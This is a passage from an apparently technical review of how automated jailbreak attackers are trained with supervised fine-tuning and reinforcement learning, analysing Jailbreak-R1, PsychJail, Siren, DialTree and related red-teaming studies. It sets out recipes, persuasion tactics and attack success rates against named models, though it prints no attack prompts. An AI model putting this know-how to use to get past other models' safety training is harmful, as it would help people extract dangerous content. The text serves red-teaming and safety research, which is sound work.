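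Rewriting preserves safety training, which also matters less for an attacker than for a chatbot. It could even be a drawback, because an attacker has to stop refusing to write jailbreaks. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their chat model on a mixed set of everyday instructions, the share of safe answers under jailbreak attempts fell from 88.9% to 26.5%. When the training answers were rewritten, it fell only to 72.7%. Their training data were harmless, so the results don't show whether rewriting would slow the loss of refusals when the demonstrations are attacks.

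### What rewriting may lose

When a language model rewrites a jailbreak, the new version may fail even if it keeps the original idea. Some jailbreaks succeed because their wording is strange, and a model removes strange wording when it writes in its own style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when language models polished or rephrased human texts, the texts kept their meaning but became more alike in style.

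The procedure also assumes that the model can use the example well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a model that has seen a demonstration approximates the best next version of itself. This is a bold assumption for jailbreaks, since Guo and colleagues use demonstrations because the base model knows too little about jailbreaks. Qwen might misunderstand a tactic, write a milder version, or refuse.

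*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a model can be a poor teacher in an unfamiliar field. The paper reports tests of Shenfeld and colleagues' method on four datasets of science questions and tool use. The method lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy from 48.0% to 41.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 70.5%. The comparison with Guo and colleagues' version is imperfect, because in Shenfeld and colleagues' method the model being trained writes its answers without seeing the demonstration, and a copy that has seen it only corrects them. In Guo and colleagues' version the model sees the example while writing, which should make gross errors rarer.

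A check after rewriting would catch some of these failures. Yang and colleagues kept the original solution to a mathematics problem whenever the rewritten one reached a different final answer. *RAFT* (2026), a method for adapting models to specialist fields, discards rewrites whose meaning has strayed too far from the original. Guo and colleagues list no such check. They had a classifier for detecting attacks that miss their goal, but they describe using it on the collected jailbreaks, before Qwen wrote the new ones. They could easily have run it again on the new attacks, and removing refusals would have been even easier. Checking that each new attack uses the same tactic as its example is harder and would probably need a capable language model as a judge.

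Guo and colleagues found that both the success and the diversity of the attacks rose substantially after the supervised start, so despite the losses, the rewritten set evidently taught the model something it wasn't already doing. But they didn't train a second attacker on the original jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether rewriting helped or whether the attacker improved in spite of it.

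### Planning before attacking

Each demonstration begins with a plan, in which the model states its task, analyses the goal and chooses a strategy. Guo and colleagues compared attackers with and without this step over an increasing number of attempts. Only asking for a plan in the instructions didn't improve the attacks. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the attacker that learned to plan did considerably better than the one that didn't.

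The most likely explanation is that Qwen had the example jailbreak in its context when it wrote the plans for the demonstrations, so those plans could include a tactic that the model wouldn't have produced on its own. Fine-tuning then taught the attacker to write such plans without the example. A model that is only told to plan is limited to its own ideas, and planning may even give a safety-trained model more opportunity to conclude that it should refuse.

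Writing the plan first also separates the choice of tactic from the wording of the attack. If $p$ is the plan and $a$ the attack, the attacker's probability for the whole output is

$$\pi_\theta(p, a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(p \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x, p)$$

The attacker can vary its tactics by sampling different plans and still write each attack carefully. Without a plan, the opening words of the attack largely determine the tactic, and the model tends to open with its default phrasing.

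However, the comparison doesn't show that the attacker follows its plans. Planning also gives the model more text to compute with before it commits to an attack, which might help regardless of the plan's content. Training another attacker on demonstrations with the plans shuffled among them would separate the two explanations. If that attacker performed just as well, the plans' content couldn't be responsible for the improvement.

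### How fine-tuning spreads probability

Guo and colleagues made two passes through 2,000 demonstrations in batches of 8, for a total of 500 updates. They set the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, to 50 times the rate they later used in reinforcement learning. Under the usual training algorithms, a single supervised update can therefore change the attacker much more than a reinforcement learning update.

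Supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and this gives the attacker a reason to keep every one of them possible. The loss on a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the mass-covering property. It comes from the direction of the divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, which runs from the data to the model:

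$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any attack in the data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) proves that training on weighted examples minimises a divergence in the same direction. Filtering or reweighting the demonstrations therefore changes which attacks the model covers, but training still pushes the model to cover all the attacks that remain.

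Reward maximisation does not create this pressure. Suppose there are three possible attacks on a goal, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the demonstrations. A succeeds 10% of the time, and B and C each succeed 30% of the time. The table shows scores for four attackers under both objectives.

| Probability of A, B, C | Average log-likelihood of the demonstrations | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
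| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −1.03 | 20.0% |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | −3.23 | 29.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | −∞ | 30.0% |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −∞ | 30.0% |

Maximum likelihood scores the first attacker highest because it copies the proportions in the data, so it spends half its attempts on the weakest attack. The last two attackers earn the same reward, so reward maximisation gives no incentive to keep C, even though C works as well as B and would expose a different fault in the target. Guo and colleagues' diversity reward and KL penalty are meant to add that incentive.

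Unlike in the simplified example, each goal in Jailbreak-R1's data has roughly one demonstration, so the attacker is never trained on A, B and C for the same goal. It has to learn that a tactic demonstrated on one goal would also suit others. Training on many goals encourages this, but maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee it. The attacker could instead associate each tactic with the subject it happened to appear with. Choosing the goals at random, as Guo and colleagues did, should weaken such associations.

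Maximum likelihood training also does nothing to preserve attacks outside the data. Zhu and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning treats the demonstrated token as the only right answer at each position and lowers the probability of every alternative, including good ones. In their method, a copy of the model that has seen the whole demonstration assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens, and the model being trained learns to match them. Averaged over their four datasets, this improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For an attacker, greater variety could matter more than the gain in accuracy, since each plausible alternative is another attack to explore.

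Even an attack that the model does cover may be too rare to be useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the data that the model produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so lower is better. Suppose an attack makes up 5% of the data and the attacker produces it 0.1% of the time. It is 50 times too rare, so it counts as missing at $N=10$ but not at $N=100$. Chen and colleagues prove that this measure determines how well a model does when it can make many attempts and keep the best. They think GRPO also needs some form of coverage, though they acknowledge that the theory for it is less complete.

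Their results support using a supervised start, but with some caution. They show that maximum likelihood training tends to improve coverage of the training data, and can do so faster than it improves the average fit. But they see little hope of covering a task that the data don't cover, and obsolete jailbreaks may not cover a new target. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, coverage also sometimes got worse with further training even as the average fit kept improving.

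A developer who watches only the average loss could therefore train for too long and lose the rarer tactics. A tactic that appears in one of 2,000 demonstrations makes up 0.05% of the data. If the attacker reproduced that frequency, the tactic would appear about 18 times in the roughly 36,000 attacks that Jailbreak-R1 wrote during reinforcement learning. If the attacker used the tactic 50 times less often, it would probably never appear. Saving several versions of the attacker during fine-tuning and counting the tactics in a large sample from each would help the developer decide when to stop.

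## What the supervised stage should teach and leave open

Demonstrations can teach an attacker to comply when asked for a jailbreak, how to format its output, which tactics exist, and which attacks work. Researchers disagree about which of these matter. Some want the supervised stage to supply attacks that have already succeeded, so that exploration starts from something effective. Others want it to supply only a range of tactics and an output format, and leave reinforcement learning to discover which tactics work. The choice determines whether a developer filters the demonstrations for success or only for form.

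Jailbreak-R1 falls between the two, since its demonstrations were meant to supply missing knowledge but nobody checked that they worked. But Guo and colleagues do worry about committing too early, since they blame strict rewards at the start of reinforcement learning for local optima.

### A repertoire without a ranking

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, make the clearest case for leaving the choice of tactics open. Their attacker, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, talks to a target for up to five turns. At each turn it analyses the target's last reply, names one of 40 persuasion tactics drawn from social psychology, and writes a message. Only the message reaches the target. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $n$ the analysis, $c$ the tactic and $m$ the message, the attacker's probability for a turn is

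$$\pi_\theta(n,c,m \mid x,h) = \pi_\theta(n \mid x,h)\;\pi_\theta(c \mid x,h,n)\;\pi_\theta(m \mid x,h,n,c)$$

Feng and colleagues want the supervised stage to teach this sequence without making the attacker prefer any particular $c$.

An uncensored 405-billion-parameter teacher model wrote the demonstrations by attacking four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using each goal against only one of them. When a turn broke the format, the teacher received a note about the error and tried again. The researchers kept a conversation if every turn could be parsed and every tactic label exactly matched one of the 40 names. They ignored whether the target gave in, because selecting for success would favour whatever happened to work on those four models.

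This produced 5,686 conversations of five turns each, split almost evenly among the targets. The attacker trained on them for three passes and then had 500 GRPO updates on 520 other goals. It could earn up to 12 points per turn for correct formatting, plus a reward for success that was larger if the success came early. A malformed turn ended the conversation before the target saw that turn, and the attacker lost the success reward.

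The table shows average scores over three benchmarks when Feng and colleagues removed one component at a time, training and testing against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of the attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0% |
| No extra reward for early success | 90.4% |
| Success reward kept despite malformed turns | 87.7% |
| No formatting points | 84.4% |
| No supervised start | 66.5% |

Removing the supervised start cost 26.5 percentage points, about three times as much as removing anything else.

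### Format or knowledge

Feng and colleagues attribute this loss to formatting, arguing that without the supervised start, most early conversations end in a malformed turn and training "never accumulates a usable gradient". The result doesn't fit so strong a claim. If the tests applied the same parsing rule as the training, an attacker that succeeds on 66.5% of goals must have written readable turns in at least 66.5% of its conversations. The formatting points also give GRPO something to learn from when every attack fails. A conversation that earns 9 of 12 points on its first turn and then breaks off gets a format reward of 0.15, while one with five perfect turns gets 1.

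Formatting could still explain the gap if the attacker without a supervised start learned the format incompletely. If its readable conversations succeeded as often as those of the complete version, about 28% of its test conversations would have to fail through bad formatting to bring its ASR down to 66.5%. Counting the malformed conversations would show whether this happened, but the ablation gives only the ASR.

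The ablation is even weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the tactics. The attacker's instructions include the name, definition and an example of all 40 tactics at every turn, and the version without a supervised start presumably had the same instructions, so it lacked practice with the tactics but not information about them. It also did not get to imitate a teacher 135 times its size, whose messages were probably better than its own even when they failed. Because the fine-tuned attacker is the reference policy for the KL penalty, removing the supervised stage presumably changed that reference too.

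A better test would be to fine-tune an attacker on harmless conversations in the same format, such as attempts to persuade a friend to try a new restaurant, and then run the same reinforcement learning. If that attacker also reached about 93%, the attack content of the demonstrations would hardly matter. If it stayed near 66%, format could not be the main reason for the gap.

### How open the choice really was

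Demonstrations chosen without regard to success still aren't neutral, because a tactic that the teacher rarely chose starts out rare in the attacker too. In tests after reinforcement learning, the attacker used 27 of the 40 tactics, and a few of them produced most of the successes. Feng and colleagues measured a Shannon entropy of 1.08 to 1.78 bits for these successes, depending on the target, which is equivalent to two to three and a half tactics sharing them equally. They attribute the unused tactics to reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but the teacher may have neglected some of them as well. Comparing tactic counts before and after reinforcement learning would separate these two explanations.

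The attacker could also invent tactics during reinforcement learning, because the rule about valid names applied only to the demonstrations. Yet all 9,663 readable turns in the tests used a name from the list. The supervised start and the instructions seem to have limited the attacker to the listed names, even if they left open which ones it would prefer.

Checking a label's name doesn't show whether the message uses that tactic. Feng and colleagues asked two other language models to judge this for 400 demonstration turns, and both agreed that the message matched its label in 78.3% of cases. Among opening turns, only 52.6% matched, apparently because the teacher often made small talk and labelled it as a tactic. Reinforcement learning largely corrected this, with 83.9% of opening turns matching afterward, though the reward never checked whether labels were accurate.

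### What a success filter passes on

Suppose a teacher writes 100 demonstrations for each of three tactics, and the developer keeps only those that succeed against one collection target. The attacker will later face a different target with other weaknesses.

| Tactic | Success on collection target | Demonstrations kept | Share of filtered set | Success on new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 73% | 5% |
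| B | 20% | 20 | 24% | 20% |
| C | 2% | 2 | 2% | 30% |

If the attacker reproduces the proportions in its data, filtering raises its initial success on the collection target from 27% to 49%. On the new target, filtering lowers initial success from 18% to 9% because it almost eliminates tactic C, the best one there. It also reduces the share of GRPO groups of six that would include at least one attack using C from 91% to 14%. Reinforcement learning would still favour C whenever it appeared, but would have far fewer chances to do so.

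The general rule is simple. Let $a$ be a tactic's success rate on the collection target and $b$ its rate on the new one, with averages taken over the unfiltered demonstrations. The filtered attacker's initial success on the new target is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]}{\mathbb{E}[a]} = \mathbb{E}[b] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

Filtering therefore helps when the same tactics tend to work on both targets, and it hurts when different ones do.

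Rates from PsychJail suggest that real targets can share enough weaknesses for filtering demonstrations on one target to help a little against another. Three of its tactics succeeded in 63%, 47% and 34% of uses against Qwen2.5-7B, and in 38%, 53% and 10% against Llama-3.1-8B. If the demonstrations used these tactics equally often, filtering on Qwen would raise the initial success rate against Llama from 34% to 36%, and filtering on Llama itself would raise it to 43%. These figures are rough because the trained attacker chose when to use each tactic and the three tactics aren't a random sample.

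Selecting attacks that succeed on an easy target can produce an attacker that does much worse on other models. When Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Mistral-7B, it scored 94.6% on that model but averaged only 57.2% on the other three. An attacker trained against the more resistant Gemma-2-9B scored 80.5% on its own target and 84.6% on the rest. Reinforcement learning selects much more strongly than a single round of filtering, but both favour whatever works on the chosen target.

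Success filtering also reduces variety. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared the successful attacks with all valid attacks before each training update. The successful ones were closer together every time, including in the first round, when the attacker was still untrained. Yet they also helped predict which new attacks would succeed. New attacks whose nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others, even when the target had been updated in between.

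A filter based on the final result also keeps conversation turns that contributed little to the attack, and an attacker that imitates whole successful conversations will learn many of them. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) deleted one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks and had the target answer the last message again. The answer was still harmful in 52.9% of cases. The attacker may also learn habits that suit only one target. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, while those on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rarely did, so demonstrations of persistence collected from Qwen might be poor training data for attacking gpt-oss.

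Leaving out the success filter also has a drawback, because worthless demonstrations stay in. Adding 700 demonstrations that fail on every target to the example above lowers the unfiltered attacker's initial success on the new target from 18% to 5.5%. The filtered attacker stays at 9% because the filter removes all 700. Even on this new target, which suits the filter badly, the two attackers break even when about half of the demonstrations are worthless. A developer with a strong teacher can probably do without the filter, but one with a large collection of old jailbreaks probably needs it.

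### Imitating attacks that worked

In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) do select for successful attacks. They wrote a few conversations by hand that split a harmful request into three or four milder questions, then had a language model produce variations. They sent these to an advanced model, such as GPT-4o, and kept each conversation up to a turn where the answer was harmful. They reasoned that an attack that gets past a strong model should also work on weaker ones.

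After supervised fine-tuning, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to give a preferred text a higher probability than a rejected one. The rejected texts came from a weaker model and were often badly formatted, ineffective or not in English. This stage teaches the attacker to avoid poor outputs, but it involves no exploration, so it can't reveal that a tactic missing from the filtered data works on a new target.

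Zhao and Zhang tested each stage on 50 goals with a Mistral-7B attacker. They trained attackers on two ways of splitting a request, each separately and both together. The table shows their results averaged over four targets.

| Training | First approach | Second approach | Both approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Supervised only | 42.5% | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| DPO only | 40.5% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
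| Supervised, then DPO | 39.0% | 64.5% | 67.5% |

Supervised training alone produced most of the improvement. Adding DPO helped substantially when the data included both approaches, but made little difference when it included only one. With so few goals, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Zhao and Zhang say the two stages work best together, but this is true only of the last two columns.

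The gains also varied by target in a way that fits the argument about filtering. With both approaches in the data, supervised training raised the ASR from 12% to 68% on GPT-4o, but only from 2% to 10% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of that difference must come from Claude's greater resistance, since every version of the attacker did poorly against it. Siren has no version trained on unfiltered conversations, so its results show that imitating successful attacks helps, but not that filtering caused the gains.

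Its judge was also lenient. The judge was instructed to check whether an answer contained anything harmful, and the instructions didn't mention the goal. A conversation that had drifted to a different harmful subject could therefore pass the filter and count as a success in the tests.

### When reinforcement learning erases the format

If the supervised start is mainly meant to teach a format, the attacker has to retain that format during later training. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) found in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* that the attacker may lose it. Their method, DialTree, trains an attacker to hold conversations of up to five turns, with a plan before each message. At each turn the attacker tries several continuations, so the conversation branches into a tree.

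DialTree's supervised stage trained the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, for two passes through 397 conversations in which another model had played both attacker and target. This was meant to weaken the attacker's refusals and teach it the format. The researchers say it frequently refused to write attacks without this stage, though they give no results for a version that skipped it. After the supervised stage alone, the attacker's average attack success rate over 12 targets was 37%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 81.5%. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 1.5% to 71%. For this recipe, a brief supervised stage gave reinforcement learning enough to build on, even though the attacker still rarely succeeded against the hardest targets after that stage.

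But malformed outputs rose from close to zero after the supervised stage to more than 70% during reinforcement learning. Within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation contained a malformed turn, and the reward collapsed.

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues suspect that the penalty for failed attacks also damaged the formatting. About 60% of early conversations failed, and training lowers the probability of everything in a failed conversation, including correctly placed format markers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. In a group with four successes and six failures, each success gets an advantage of 1.22 and each failure gets −0.82, so the effects on markers that appear in all ten conversations should roughly cancel. When the researchers left the markers out of the updates, almost every conversation was still malformed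 after 60 steps.

Another likely cause is that training did not directly penalize malformed outputs. DialTree discards malformed branches before the update, so they never receive a negative advantage. Changes to the model's other behavior could then erode the format uncorrected. The KL penalty was also weak, at a tenth of the strength used in PsychJail.

The remedy that worked was to ignore the markers in failed conversations but still reinforce them in successful ones. With this change, fewer than half of the conversations contained a malformed turn for most of training, and the reward rose steadily. PsychJail's attacker, which earned points for correct formatting at every turn, kept nearly all its conversations readable throughout. The two systems differ in too many ways to credit this result to the formatting points alone, but rewarding the format directly is a simple precaution.

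Discarding malformed branches can help. In a smaller version of DialTree, keeping them lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 12 points on the three targets tested. A developer could stop these branches from continuing but still count them as failures in the update, which would penalize the attacker for losing the format it learned.

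## How reinforcement learning reweights and narrows the starting attacker

Reinforcement learning can undo the formatting learned in a supervised start, and it also changes how often the attacker uses each tactic. How much the KL penalty limits this change depends on the penalty's strength β and on how much better some attacks work than others.

### The ideal solution

Suppose training could find the best possible attacker for one goal, with no sampling error and unlimited time. Let $R(y)$ be the average reward of attack $y$ over the target's random answers. The attacker's probabilities must add up to 1 and maximise

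$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

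Each attack's new probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which uses this derivation, describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gets there by rewriting the objective:

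$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every attacker, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other attacker scores as well. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

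For a supervised start, the useful quantity is the ratio between two attacks $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the fine-tuned attacker, which also serves as the reference, uses attack family A 999 times for every use of family B. If the two families succeed equally often, the exponential is 1, so the ideal attacker still uses A 999 times as often as B. An imbalance in the demonstrations can therefore remain even after perfect training.

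If B works better than A, the outcome depends heavily on β. The table shows B's share in the ideal attacker when B starts at 0.1%.

| B's success rate minus A's | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 points | 0.16% | 0.35% | 95.7% |
| 10 points | 0.27% | 1.2% | over 99.99% |
| 30 points | 2.0% | 64% | over 99.99% |

Guo and colleagues used 0.04 in the later part of their reinforcement learning, and Tava used 0.005. At the higher values, the starting mix largely determines the final one unless the families differ greatly in success. At 0.005, a five-point difference is enough for B to replace A almost entirely.

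### Whether the penalty protects variety

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this formula. The ideal solution gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference allows, so *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty rules out mode collapse. But a nonzero probability offers little protection in practice. With β at 0.005, the ideal solution divides the starting odds of an attack that always fails, relative to one that always succeeds, by about $e^{200}$, so nobody will ever see the failing attack.

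GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take the other side in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that collapse depends on the shape of $\pi^*$ as well as on the direction of the divergence, which is a common explanation. Maximising the penalised reward means minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$, the reverse of the direction in supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this reverse direction tends to favour concentrating on one good region and ignoring others. But $\pi^*$ is itself narrow when the penalty is weak, or when good answers all earn the same reward but start with unequal probabilities, and a perfect optimiser would then produce a narrow attacker.

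Their remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the ideal solution gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions. In the example with equal success rates, B would need an extra reward of $\beta\ln 999$, or about 0.28 when β is 0.04, to become as common as A. A developer could apply this correction only to attacks that the training program can identify as rare and successful.

A real language model may also be unable to reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 and 1 with a small β, where the ideal attacker would write all successful attacks in their original proportions and almost no failures. The exact boundary between success and failure is hard to learn, but repeating one successful attack is easy because the model only has to make the right token likely at each position.

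The value of β can determine whether training favours a varied but slightly unreliable attacker or a reliable specialist. Suppose the varied attacker succeeds 90% of the time and has a divergence of 1 from the reference. The specialist always succeeds by using a single tactic that made up one in 1,000 of the reference's attacks, which gives a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. With β at 0.04, the varied attacker scores 0.86 and the specialist 0.72. With β at 0.005, they score 0.90 and 0.97, so training favours the specialist.

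A stronger penalty is only a partial solution, because it also holds back better attacks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper changes the objective so that the model samples outcomes in proportion to their reward.

### Attacks that training never samples

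The ideal solution assumes that training knows the reward of every possible attack. In practice it learns only from attacks that the attacker writes. In the last stage of Jailbreak-R1's training, that was about 30,000 attacks. If a family starts with a probability of one in a million and stays there, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{30{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.03} \approx 3\%$$

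If this family always succeeded and every other attack always failed, the ideal attacker with β at 0.04 would use it more than 99.99% of the time. But real training would have a 97% chance of never sampling an attack from the family, and so never rewarding one. It would take about three million attacks to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one.

Demonstrations could help most here, because a supervised start can make a family of tactics discoverable without making it frequent. If imitation raised the family's probability to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one appearance in 30,000 attacks would be 95%. The attacker would still need a success in an informative group, and probably several, before the family became common.

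Both worked examples are idealised. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group, which enlarges differences between attacks. When 5% of attacks succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so a reward gap weighs roughly 4.6 times as much against the same KL penalty. Training also takes a limited number of noisy steps, so it may stop long before it reaches $\pi^*$, and chance can shift the balance between two equally effective families.

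The probability of an unsampled family can also change, because all attacks share the same model weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, analyse this interaction for models that solve mathematics problems. If training reinforces output $j$ with advantage $A_j$ and learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of output $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i) \approx \eta A_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j)$$

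On a set of competition problems, solutions mostly reinforced others that used the same method but had weak or negative effects on those that used different methods. If attacks behave similarly, rewarding a common tactic won't reliably make a rare one more likely.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to raise or lower together. They prove that, under certain assumptions about learning rate and answer length, a model trained with GRPO is likely to put nearly all its probability for a question on one strategy. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, which agrees with the ratio formula above. Because their definition of a strategy is technical, the theorem doesn't imply that an attacker must end up using only one recognisable family of jailbreak.

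### The first reinforcement-trained attackers

The trade-off between success and variety appeared in the first work of this kind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that made a chatbot give offensive replies. Both the attacker and the target were versions of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker on 90% of the successful questions, for only one pass to preserve variety.

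Reinforcement learning started from this supervised model. The researchers added a KL penalty, with the supervised model as the reference, to prevent training from collapsing onto a single successful question. They weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − α, then compared three values of α. The table shows the results, including a second measure of variety, the share of three-word sequences that were distinct.

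| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Supervised start only | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the attacker's success and cut the share of distinct sequences by more than half. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Yet the penalty's weight relative to the reinforcement learning loss fell only modestly, from 0.67 to 0.43. These values can't be compared directly with the β of later recipes because the reward was on a different scale, but one would expect such sensitivity when β appears inside an exponential.

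The supervised stage also reduced variety, although much less. As an alternative to fine-tuning, Perez and colleagues put five earlier questions into the untrained attacker's prompt, choosing successful ones more often. This attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time, with a self-BLEU of 44.3. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by only one percentage point more and reduced variety further. At α = 0.4, the reinforcement-trained attacker was about as successful and as varied as questions written by paid human adversaries, which drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time and had a self-BLEU of 48.5.

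Every reinforcement learning run began from the supervised model, so the experiment can't show whether that start reduced or increased the later narrowing. It does show that starting from a supervised model and penalizing movement away from it does not guarantee variety.

### Narrowing without a supervised start

Tava's experiments show that attackers can narrow without having imitated any jailbreaks. The first experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker in three runs, each with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the target, and rewarded only success. Tava measured the spread of the attacks by embedding distance, relative to the untrained attacker. Under a threshold fixed in advance, a run counted as narrowed if its spread fell clearly below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective.

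The table gives the spread and the ASR@1 at the three planned checks. All success rates are against the original target, without its later safety training.

| Attacker updates | Run 1: spread, ASR@1 | Run 2: spread, ASR@1 | Run 3: spread, ASR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.08, 0.42 | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.79, 0.58 |
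| 24 | 0.63, 0.85 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.77 |

All three runs met the criterion at the end and none did earlier. The final spread was 0.61 to 0.63, so by this measure the attackers had lost nearly two-fifths of their original variety. The ASR@1 had risen to between 0.58 and 0.85. These figures come from freshly sampled attacks, so they differ slightly from the scores at the last regular checkpoint. With only 26 goals, a change in three outcomes moves the ASR@1 by 12 points.

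The decline was uneven. In Run 1, the spread reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Run 3 began near 1 and then fell. A developer who measured variety only in the first few updates could have concluded that training was increasing it. Later readings also fluctuated. Run 1 rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, then fell again.

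Some of the loss in spread occurs because the attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in embedding space. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final spreads were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length seems to account for roughly a fifth of the decline. This estimate is imprecise because most of the trained attackers' output fell into the longest of three length bands, which had no upper limit.

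The attackers' tactics also changed. Automatic labeling classified 65% of the untrained attackers' 20 successes as format transformation, meaning attacks that ask for the content as a summary, translation or piece of code, and none as fictional or hypothetical framing. In the last three updates, hypothetical framing accounted for 63% of successes and format transformation for 16%. Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in hypothetical framing, but Run 3 divided most of its successes among four families of tactics. Run 3 lost as much embedding spread as Run 1, so its attacks must have become more alike within families.

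The three runs provide weaker statistical evidence for the exact size of the loss than their consistent results suggest. They all used the same development goals, and Tava decided to stop after seeing that the spread had fallen below the threshold in each run. The planned tests on other goals never took place. Still, the spread fell for 22 to 24 of the 25 goals that Tava could compare in each run, so a few unusual goals can't explain the result.

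### Where the narrowing starts

In a follow-up, Tava examined which part of the training loop causes the loss. One possibility is that the attacker narrows because the target learns to refuse familiar attacks, leaving fewer that work. The study compared an attacker trained against an adapting target, one trained against a frozen target, and one trained at half the learning rate against an adapting target. Each version was run once, all with the same random seed.

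| | Adapting target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
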